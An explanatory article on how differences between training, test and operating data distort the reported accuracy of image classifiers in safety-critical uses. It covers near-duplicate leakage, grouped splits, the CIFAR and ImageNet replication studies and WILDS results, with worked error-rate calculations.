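# How the Distance Between Training and Test Data Affects the Measured Accuracy of Image Classifiers in Safety-Critical Systems

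## What a reported accuracy measures and what distribution shift is

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images instead of following hand-written rules. Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, which is the share of test images it labels correctly. Anyone who puts a classifier into a car, a train or a medical device needs to know how often it will be wrong in use. The reported accuracy gives an estimate of this, but sometimes a poor one, depending mostly on which images the developers tested on.

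### Training and testing a classifier

An image x is stored as a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are called weights. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) describes a typical last stage, in which the numbers pass through two further layers, then a layer with one output for each class, then a function called softmax, which turns the outputs into positive scores that add up to one. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

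A network learns its weights from a training set of labelled images. The training program computes scores for a small batch of these images, compares them with the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is large when the correct class has a low score. After many passes, the average loss over the training set is small. Because the loss is averaged, a kind of image that makes up one in ten thousand of the training set has very little effect on the weights. Cross-entropy also doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that labelling a person as road is more safety-critical than labelling a bus as a truck.

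High accuracy on the training set shows very little about how well a classifier will do on new images. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label. The program is perfect on the training set but may have to guess at random on anything new. Developers therefore keep some labelled images, called the test set, out of training and measure performance on those. Most also set aside a validation set for comparing designs and settings, so that they don't use the test set to make any choices.

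Classification assigns a label to an object that has already been found. Detection includes finding every object in a scene, drawing a box around each and labelling it. Diet and colleagues cut single objects out of driving images and scored the label and the position of the box separately. Heavy rain harmed labelling more than box placement, while heavy fog did the reverse. A classifier's accuracy figure therefore covers only the cut-outs it received and leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

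### Test error and population error

Write f for the trained classifier and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for the n test images with their correct labels. The test error is an average over this finite list:

test error = (1/n) × (number of test images for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ)

Now imagine a source that could go on supplying labelled images for ever, each kind with its own fixed probability. That is what a probability distribution p(x, y) over images and labels amounts to. The population error is the expected value of the test error over this distribution, or more simply:

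population error = probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from p

Nobody can observe the population error directly, so researchers estimate it with the test error. For the estimate to be valid, the test images must be random draws from p, and the classifier must be independent of them. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) calls this independence "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning".

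The first condition fails when someone collects test images wherever it is easiest. Failures of independence are harder to notice. A test image may be almost identical to a training image, for example the next frame of the same video, so a network can score well by memorizing its training images. A team may also try twenty versions of its network on one test set and report the best score. If each version has a one-in-twenty chance of a misleading score, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one misleading score is about 64%. The problem is worse if the team designs each version after looking at the previous score. Dive into Deep Learning states that once information from a test set has leaked to the modeller, it can never again be a true test set in the strict sense.

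A report should also make clear which quantity its accuracy figure describes. For language models, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. The same distinction applies to images. If a network mislabels 12 of 4,000 test images, that result describes only those images, and a claim about how the network performs on the road requires its error rate on a wider population of images that resemble road conditions.

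### Misclassification, false negatives and false positives

The misclassification rate is the share of images given the wrong label, or one minus accuracy. For safety purposes, it is more useful than accuracy. When accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%, a drop of less than one percentage point, errors rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 images to 1 in 100. A system that classifies 10,000 objects a day would make 100 errors a day instead of 10.

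The misclassification rate still lumps together mistakes of very different kinds. Take an invented test set of 10,000 cut-outs of traffic signs, 100 of which show stop signs:

| | Output "stop sign" | Output "other sign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other signs | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |

The classifier makes 50 mistakes on the 10,000 images, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Its false negative rate, the share of stop signs that it fails to recognise, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Its false positive rate, the share of other signs that it wrongly labels as stop signs, is 30 out of 9,900, or about 0.3%. Hardly anyone would want this classifier in a car, but its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because even a program that always answered "other sign" would be 99% accurate.

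Which rate matters more depends on what the system does with the label. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) notes that failing to recognise a pedestrian can end in a fatal collision, while mistaking another object for a pedestrian may cause needless braking, which is less dangerous. Not every false negative is a hazard. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network confuses an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop with another sign that gives the same order, and the car still stops. A safety engineer can learn more from a table of which class the network confuses with which, and how often, than from any single rate.

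### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions from which two sets of labelled images are drawn. The probability of an image x with label y, p(x, y), equals p(x) × p(y|x), the frequency of the image times the probability of the label given that image. It also equals p(y) × p(x|y), the frequency of the class times the probability of the image given that class. The three standard kinds of shift are changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x).

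In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, p(y|x), does not, so each image keeps the same correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual example of night driving. A cyclist is still a cyclist after dark, but the contrast and brightness of the image are different, so weights that work well on daytime images may work poorly on night images. If the test set contains no night images, the error rate at night cannot be calculated from the daytime results.

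In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. For example, a city builds cycle lanes and cyclists become a larger share of road users, but they look the same as before. The overall error rate changes even though the classifier does not, because it is an average of the error rates for each class, weighted by how common the classes are. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of cars and 10% of cyclists. If the test set is 5% cyclists and 95% cars, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If 30% of the road users are cyclists and the rest are cars, it is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%. The error rates for each class remain correct, which is a good reason to report them. Many well-known test sets are open to this problem because they hold equally many images of every class, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that real-world photographs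 are far less evenly distributed.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image has a different correct label than before. For example, if a road authority gives an existing symbol a new meaning, a photograph of a sign that meant "no lorries" last year may need the label "no vehicles over 3.5 tonnes" this year. If the authority instead gives an old rule a new symbol, the old photographs keep their labels, and the change is a covariate shift. Unlabelled images may not reveal a concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a world in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

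A real shift can fit more than one of these definitions. More cyclists in traffic means more images of cyclists, so p(x) changes along with p(y). When every image has exactly one possible correct label, a label shift is also a covariate shift. Papers differ in how they use the terms. Diet and colleagues let a concept shift include a change in p(x), and Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a picture in which a new class appears. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the definition of label shift used here and notes that it is also called prior probability shift. Anyone reading a test report should check which definition it uses. New classes deserve particular attention because no rate measured on the old classes covers them. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are absent from many older detection datasets and whose riders a network would generally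 label as pedestrians.

### Training, test and operating data

So far "shift" has meant a difference between two distributions, but a deployed system involves three: those from which the training set, the test set, and the operating data are drawn. Operating data are the images the system classifies in use, and the operating error rate is the misclassification rate on those images. If all three distributions are equal, performance on the test set is representative of performance in the field, as *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) explains for microscope images of plankton.

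Developers usually collect labelled images and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The random split means that both sets come from the same distribution, but it does not ensure that this distribution matches the images the classifier will receive in deployment.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that wanted a network to recognise the roadside. Labelled photographs are expensive, so the company added images from a game engine to its training data. The network did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the network had learned to recognise that texture. The story includes no names or numbers, so it illustrates how this failure happens but doesn't show how common it is.

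An in-distribution test uses images from the same distribution as the training set, and an out-of-distribution test uses images from a different one. Both terms compare the test set only with the training set, which slightly obscures the danger that the test set differs from the images the classifier will see in operation. For example, a network might be trained on German motorways in summer and tested on Norwegian roads in winter. This is an out-of-distribution test, but if the car is for sale in Spain, the result may be no closer to the operating error rate than the in-distribution result. A safety engineer needs the score from a test set that matches operation, even if that set differs from the training set and the score is disappointing.

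Abrecht and colleagues state that nobody can accurately estimate performance in the field from test data that do not match the domain of use. The mismatch may come from a different region, weather, camera or way of processing the image. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts barely affect performance. But a classifier tends to fail silently, returning a label for every image whether or not the label is right. To measure the operating error rate directly, one needs correct labels for operating data, and Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, note that producing them during operation is often impossible.

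### What a 95% confidence interval covers

Careful reports include an interval with the accuracy, for instance "97.1% (95% confidence interval 96.8% to 97.4%)". The interval reflects only how far the test error might lie from the population error because of the random choice of test images. If one drew many test sets of the same size from the same distribution and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population value.

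For a test error e on n independent images, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). With e = 2.9% and n = 10,000, the half-width is 0.33 percentage points, which matches the interval above. The width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. Frames from the same drive are not independent, so 10,000 frames from 100 drives provide far less information than 10,000 images drawn independently.

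The best of 30 classifiers that Recht and colleagues examined on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, was 97.1% accurate on the original test set. They then assembled about 2,000 new test images from the same parent collection, matching the mix of search keywords and following the original labelling instructions. On the new images, the same classifier was 93.0% accurate, with a confidence interval of 91.8% to 94.0%, well below the interval for the original score. Its error rate rose from 2.9% to 7.0%, or about 2.4 times as high. Recht and colleagues doubted that years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, since the newer and more accurate models lost less accuracy than the older ones. They attributed it to small differences between the two sets of images, which they had worked hard to avoid.

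The first interval was correct. It covers only chance in sampling from one distribution, and the new images came from a slightly different one. A larger test set would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to 93%. The interval also doesn't account for near-duplicates and wrong labels in the test set, because they change what the average measures, and adding more images of the same sort repeats the fault.

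### Safety cases and operational design domains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A classifier's error rate may be part of that evidence. The stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the system is designed to work in, such as types of road, weather and times of day. Hodge and colleagues write that the safety guarantees no longer hold outside the ODD.

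An ODD lists permitted conditions but does not specify a probability distribution over them, so it does not determine which test set to use. "Day and night, dry or raining" covers both a fleet that drives mostly at noon and one that drives mostly after midnight. The same classifier can have quite different operating error rates in the two fleets, even though both always stay within the ODD.

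## Checking whether test images are too close to the training images

Near-duplicates are test images that are almost identical to training images. They are one form of leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the network during training. Leakage usually makes the error rate look lower than it is. To detect it, an engineer can trace each image's source, search for near-duplicates, and compare the accuracy under a random split with the accuracy under a split that keeps related images on the same side.

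### How test images come to resemble training images

The most obvious reason a test image can be too close to the training images is that it is a copy of one. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) audited nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs, containing 87,830 images, in *E-Waste-Bench*. They found that 42% were exact or altered copies of another image in the same collection. In the largest collection, 25,480 of 29,120 images were copies. About half of the unique images also had a near-duplicate in another collection, mostly because three of the nine collections were versions or re-uploads of one another. A developer who trained a classifier on one of these three and tested it on another would have tested it largely on training photographs.

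Video has the same effect without any copying. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, with a camera recording ten frames a second, produces 300 nearly identical images. Suppose a program randomly assigns 80% of all frames to the training set and the rest to the test set. For a given test frame, the chance that at least one of the frames just before and after it is in the training set is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

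Shared surroundings are a less obvious problem, since two images from different days may show the same street, come from the same camera or belong to the same patient. A network that has learned the background at one camera may do well on other photographs from that camera and badly elsewhere. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker. The engineers described leakage from randomly splitting images pooled from many vehicles and from recordings of the same place driven in another direction. Constant re-splitting was another cause, since it can mean that every image has been used to train some version of the network.

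Repeatedly tuning a classifier against one test set leaks information about that set into the classifier, even if no test image resembles a training image. A team can limit this by making every choice on a validation set, logging each use of the test set, and keeping a second test set unused. Measuring how much past tuning has inflated a score requires new images. Researchers have collected these for ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled web photographs.

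### Tracing where each image came from

The first check needs a table with one row per image and columns for the source file, camera, date, place and drive (or patient and hospital). For an edited image, the table also identifies the original. The engineer then lists every value that occurs in both the training set and the test set. This takes almost no computing, but it works only if someone recorded the information when the images were collected. The data fail the check if the same drive or patient is in both sets. They also fail if many images have no known origin, because overlap can't then be ruled out.

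A similarity search cannot replace this table. Lobandi and colleagues first kept near-duplicates of their test images out of the training set, then also removed training images that came from the same web page as a test image. The second step lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 percentage points. The smaller training set may have caused some of this drop, but photographs from the same page often have something in common that a search for copies will not find.

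Many developers start from a pre-trained network, which another organisation has already trained on a huge collection of web images. The table should cover those images too. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images that developers use for pre-training, for the test images of well-known datasets. They found 4.6% of the test images from ImageNet and 10.7% of those from OpenImages, another large photograph collection. If the network's supplier won't disclose the pre-training images, the safest remedy is to test on images that the team recorded after the supplier's data collection ended and never published.

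Someone must also pass the table on to the verification engineers, who can't check whether test and training images came from the same drives if they receive only a folder of test images. Babu and colleagues found that machine learning engineers saw leakage as a data-splitting problem, while design and verification engineers saw it as a problem of representativeness and scenario coverage. Teams tended to notice leakage through odd results and general reasoning, not with a specific tool.

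### Searching for near-duplicates

The search that requires the least computation uses a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Lobandi and colleagues computed a 64-bit hash for each image and put an image in a group if its hash differed from that of the group's central image by at most 6 bits. They had first tried chaining, which groups A with B and B with C, so A and C end up together even if they look different. Chaining merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into a single group. Footage of dark, empty roads may well cause the same problem.

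A hash can miss a copy with a different crop or a second photograph of the same scene. A search in feature space can find more of these:

1. Pass every training and test image through a network and keep the vector that a late layer computes.
2. For each test image, find the training image whose vector is most similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
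3. Sort the pairs from most to least similar.
4. Look at the pairs from the top of the list, and stop when they no longer show the same thing.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used this method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained a small network on each training set to obtain the vectors. One annotator sorted the pairs into exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same shot with different processing), very similar images (different shots that one can tell apart only at second glance) and different images. The annotator stopped after sorting 20 pairs in a row as different images.

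Applying a fixed similarity threshold is faster than looking at pairs of images, but it misses some copies. Ramos and colleagues counted two images as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical from 0.95 up to 0.98. They tested these thresholds on 5,000 photographs, both unaltered and after changes such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The 0.95 threshold found all of the unaltered copies but only 16% of the altered ones. It raised almost no false alarms, at most about two in ten million comparisons. Their counts of leaked images are therefore lower limits. A team can run the same test on its own data by adding altered copies to the training set and counting how many the search finds.

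The choice of network matters too. In the same trial, vectors from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, worked well for cropped and mirrored images, while vectors from DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, worked better for images with changed colours. Cropping is common when people reuse web images, but in driving footage, changes of light between two passes of the same street may matter more.

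The result of the search is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = (test images with a near-duplicate in the training set) / (all test images)

For the images of Lobandi and colleagues, the near-duplicate rate was 0.75 with a random split and 0 with a split that kept each group together. The rate also depends heavily on how near-duplicates are defined. Barz and Denzler found duplicates for 3.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while Recht and colleagues had put the share at 8%. A report should therefore give the definition along with the rate. The team can delete a few duplicates from a test set of 10,000 images, but if there are hundreds or thousands of near-identical pairs, the split is at fault and the team should make a new one.

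### How much near-duplicates change the error rate

Let d be the share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, e_d the error rate on them, and e_c the error rate on the other, clean images. Then:

reported error = d × e_d + (1 − d) × e_c

Removing test images that duplicate training images raises the measured error rate by d × (e_c − e_d), where d is the fraction of test images that are duplicates, e_c is the error rate on the other test images, and e_d is the error rate on the duplicates. The increase is large only if duplicates are common and the classifier makes far fewer errors on them than on the other images.

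In CIFAR, test images that duplicate training images are much easier to classify. Barz and Denzler found that ResNet-110, an older network design, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the whole test set. They then replaced all duplicates with new images from the collection that CIFAR was drawn from and retested six network designs. The table compares their result with two later studies, each of which removed the duplicates in a different way.

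| Test set | Source | Images affected | Remedy | Change in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Barz and Denzler | 3.25% | New test images | +0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Barz and Denzler | 10% | New test images | +2.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | Ramos and colleagues | 3.4% | Left out of the test set | −0.63 |
| Electronic waste, labels by a model | Lobandi and colleagues | 37% | Kept out of training | +3.0 |
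| Electronic waste, labels by people | Lobandi and colleagues | 37% | Kept out of training | under +0.1 |

The CIFAR figures probably overstate the effect of duplicates, because replacing images can also change the difficulty of the test set. If ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, removing them would raise its error only from 5.3% to about 5.4%. Replacing them raised it to 5.8%, which implies an error of roughly 16% on the 325 new images. Barz and Denzler inspected each new image to avoid a distribution shift, but they also rejected any that resembled an existing image, which may have left the harder ones.

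On ImageNet, the error fell when Ramos and colleagues left out the duplicates, because most of them had conflicting labels. Of the 789 test images with an identical copy in the training set, 778 had a different label there. ResNet-50 classified only 29% of those 778 correctly, but it was right on all 11 whose labels agreed. Leakage can therefore make a network look less accurate than it is. Searching for duplicates is also an easy way to find doubtful labels.

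The labels also explain the electronic-waste result. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, had labelled the training images. When the same model's labels also served as the correct answers for the test images, a classifier that had memorised a duplicate repeated the model's label, right or wrong, and its score rose. The duplicates did not measurably raise the score when human annotators supplied the correct answers. Teams that label their driving footage automatically are most at risk from this problem, because the error they measure is partly disagreement with their own labelling program.

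Other researchers have found little effect. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which covers a family of pre-trained image networks, reports that results barely changed when near-duplicates were removed from the test sets. This is consistent with the formula. A network that Ramos and colleagues tested, pre-trained on LAION, was 67.7% accurate on ImageNet images with a near-identical copy in LAION and 53.5% accurate on the rest. The images with copies made up only 4.6% of the test set, so leaving them out lowered the accuracy by just 0.6 points. Half a point hardly matters when comparing research networks, but it would double the error rate of a safety-critical system with a claimed rate of 0.5%.

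### Correcting a reported error rate

Suppose a report gives an error rate of 2%. A search finds that half of the test images are near-duplicates of training images, and that the classifier mislabels 0.1% of these. They contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 percentage points to the reported rate. The rest comes from the other half of the images, whose error rate is:

(2 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 3.9%

The 3.9% is almost twice the reported 2%, but it is less precise. Its 95% confidence interval has a half-width of about 0.54 points with the 5,000 clean images that remain, compared with about 0.27 points for the 2% with all 10,000 test images.

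The correction assumes that the clean images are otherwise like the duplicates, which may be untrue. Long waits at red lights produce many duplicates and few cyclists. Suppose cyclists make up 20% of the whole test set but 30% of the clean images, and the error rates on clean images are 6% for cyclists and 3% for everything else. The clean error is then 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 3% = 3.9%, as before. Weighted by the class mix of the whole test set, it is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.6%. The 0.3-point difference comes from the class mix, not from leakage.

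*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studies the classification of malware converted into images, uses a similar adjustment. It compares leaked and clean test images within one trained network, which keeps the training set fixed, and reweights accuracy on the clean images to match the class mix of the leaked ones. Accuracy on leaked images was 94.1% to 100%. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and did not measurably lower it on the two with little or none.

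### Splitting by group instead of by image

Removing near-duplicates still leaves test images that share a street, a camera or a hospital with the training images. To keep related images together, an engineer groups them by drive, site, camera or date and assigns each whole group to the training, validation or test set. The engineer should group the images by whatever will be new in operation. For a car that will drive on unfamiliar roads, splitting by drive is not enough if several drives follow the same road, so the engineer should split by place. For a medical device that will go to new hospitals, splitting by patient is not enough because patients in the training and test sets may come from the same hospital.

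*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training and test splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used driving datasets, include the same places. It also reports that road-mapping performance drops significantly when the training and test areas are separate. The paper takes this from earlier work and gives no figures, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Babu and colleagues describe splitting data by route as effective, but note that it depends on good metadata and costly checks.

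Grouping also leaves fewer independent samples to test on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for measuring how performance changes with new hospitals, cameras, regions and similar shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the network must predict whether a patch contains tumour tissue. Its test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides in one hospital, so it provides only one sample for estimating how well the network does at a new hospital.

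Rare classes cause another difficulty, because all examples of a class may fall into one group. For iWildCam, a WILDS dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, Koh and colleagues removed test images of any species that was absent from the training set. This allows a fair comparison between training methods, but a system in use would receive images of those species and mislabel every one. A safety team that does the same should report how many images it removed.

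### Comparing accuracy under the two splits

The last check is whether accuracy drops on images from new groups. The direct method is to train one network on a random split and another on a grouped split, with the same settings and the same number of training images. A method that takes less computation is to train one network and test it on unused images from the training groups and on images from new groups. With either method, the team should repeat the training from several random starting points, since results can vary a good deal. The check fails if the error on new groups is higher by more than this variation can explain, and the report should then lead with the result on new groups.

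Koh and colleagues used the less demanding method on both datasets. For Camelyon17, they trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and tested on a fifth. Over ten training runs, mean accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital, and 70.3% at the fifth. The misclassification rate was therefore more than four times as high at the fifth hospital (29.7%) as at the training hospitals (6.8%).

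In iWildCam, 323 cameras were divided at random into groups, and some cameras were kept out of training. The network's macro F1 score was 47.0 on photographs taken by the training cameras on different dates, and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the network recognises with the share of the network's answers for that species that are right. Macro F1 is the average over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one, and the scores should not be read as accuracies.

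The Camelyon17 gap may be too large. The 93.2% comes from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can share two-thirds of their area, so that figure may be too high. The 70.3% may be too low for a typical new hospital, because Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for its distinctive-looking images. Accuracy on the fourth hospital was almost 15 points higher. A result from a single held-out site is likely to depend heavily on which site it is, so it is better to rotate through several if the data allow.

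A classifier can also be less accurate on a new group than on known ones because the new group's images are harder to classify. To test this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The tissue was the same, so its difficulty can't explain most of the lost accuracy. The result is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs, but any team with a few labelled images from the new site can easily run the same test.

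Special training methods have not closed the gap. Koh and colleagues tried three on Camelyon17, and all three had lower accuracy at the fifth hospital (59.5% to 68.4%) than ordinary training. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still uses both datasets and states that no current method has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

### How much similarity is legitimate

Operating data can also repeat. A tram passes the same stops every day, and a camera above a factory gate films the same gate for years. Barz and Denzler's argument that near-duplicates rarely appear in real applications is plausible for web photographs but not for a tram. If developers test a tram's network only on lines absent from its training data, they will overestimate its error rate in operation.

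The right amount of similarity is the amount found in operation. To measure it, a team collects operating images, or images from a pilot run, and searches the training set for their near-duplicates with the same features and threshold as before. This needs no labels. (Researchers also use such similarities to predict accuracy, which is a harder task.) Suppose that 20% of the operating images have a near-duplicate in the training set, against 50% of the test images in the earlier example. The estimate of the operating error rate is then:

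0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 3.9% = 3.14%

This figure lies between the 2% in the report and the 3.9% on clean images. It is valid only if near-duplicates in operation are as easy to classify as those in the test set. Test frames from the same drive as the training images are usually easier, because they can be recorded a tenth of a second after a training frame, while in operation the tram returns to the same stop on a later day. The test images should therefore come from later days than the training images, even where the places are the same. The similarity search may also count a familiar stop as a near-duplicate when a small child is standing on the track, because most of the picture is unchanged. The team should check the matched operating images for such cases before it applies the 0.1%.

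The same reasoning determines which WILDS result applies to a given use. Ecologists who leave their cameras in place can use the iWildCam score for known cameras, but those who put up new ones need the lower score for new cameras. The Camelyon17 score for known hospitals does not match any real use because, as Koh and colleagues point out, nobody would have labels for a random selection of patches from a slide and none for the rest.

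## Testing on images from a new source

Splitting a dataset by drive or hospital keeps related images together, but all the images still come from one collection effort, with the same search terms, selection rules and annotators. To find out how much a score depends on that effort, a team needs a second, separately collected test set. One option is to copy the original collection process as closely as possible, which measures how sensitive the score is to details that nobody thought important. The other is to collect images that differ in a known way, such as images from another country or hospital, and measure how much that difference lowers the score.

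### How to rebuild a test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the CIFAR-10 replication described earlier and did the same for ImageNet. They copied ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as a test set. It covers 1,000 classes and comes almost entirely from the photo-sharing website Flickr. Their procedure was:

1. Collect candidates. They searched Flickr for the names of each class, at first only among photographs from the year after ImageNet's release. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on networks trained on ImageNet and favour images that such networks recognise. This produced 208,145 candidates.
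2. Ask people to check them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid also included some original ImageNet images, so the same people judged old and new ones.
3. Remove near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and ImageNet.
4. Sample ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that workers had selected the new images about as often as the original ones.
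5. Inspect every image and replace the unsuitable ones.
6. Run the classifiers only when the set is final.

The last step keeps the test set independent of the classifiers. A team that removes "bad" images after seeing which ones its network got wrong will end up with a set on which that network does well.

The inspection took 33 rounds. In one of them, Recht and colleagues noticed that about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, which were less common in the original dataset, so they replaced some with images of live sharks. Inspection was partly subjective and raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by about 4 points in total, so it can't have caused the drop that they later found.

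Matching the search keywords mattered for CIFAR-10 because the most common keyword for the original airplane images is "stealth bomber". A new set full of airliners would have had the same label but tested classifiers on a different kind of airplane. A team that collects new images of "trucks" for a driving system has the same problem if the mix of delivery vans and concrete mixers differs from the original set's.

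### Splitting the drop into three gaps

Write e_old and e_new for a classifier's test errors on the old and new test sets, and E_old and E_new for its population errors on the two distributions behind them. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

e_new − e_old = (E_old − e_old) + (E_new − E_old) + (e_new − E_new)

Recht and colleagues call the first difference the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test error is too low because developers tuned their classifiers on the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two sets of images. The third is the generalization gap, which comes only from chance in which new images were drawn, since nobody tuned a classifier on them.

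A confidence interval gives the likely size of the generalization gap. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval extends at most about 1 percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval at most about 2. The other two gaps are harder to separate because nobody can observe E_old or E_new. Recht and colleagues separated them by comparing many classifiers from about a decade of research. They reasoned that tuning should have caused a larger drop in accuracy for the later classifiers.

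### What happened to the scores

Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table lists three classifiers for each dataset, with the ratio of each classifier's new error rate to its old one.

| Dataset | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | New error / old error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
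| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | Best network (PNASNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

The better classifiers lost fewer points. Recht and colleagues summarised this with a straight line for each dataset, with accuracies in percent:

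CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than one, so each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. Heavy tuning would produce the opposite, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap caused most of the drop. They couldn't rule out that tuning had added about the same amount to every classifier's drop, which would leave the slope unchanged.

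A safety engineer should also look at the last column, where the better classifiers do worse. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If a safety case had used the 1.6% figure, the operator would have seen almost three times as many errors as expected, on images that two careful people had tried to match to the original test set.

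Recht and colleagues tried several other explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop:

- Cross-validation, which repeats training and testing with different parts of the same data held out, gave about the same accuracy as the old test set. Re-splitting the data a team already has will therefore not reveal this kind of drop.
- Retuning the settings of one network on the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
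- Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images from both sets that the classifiers found hardest. On average, they did slightly better on the new ones.

They also trained a network to tell old test images from new ones. Its best accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had only 3,200 training images, so a better detector might have succeeded. Failing to find a difference between two sets of images is weak evidence that a classifier will do equally well on both.

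### Easier images bring the old scores back

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same candidate images. They checked the labels in all three and varied only the level of agreement they required among workers. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

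| How the ten images per class were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or higher | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

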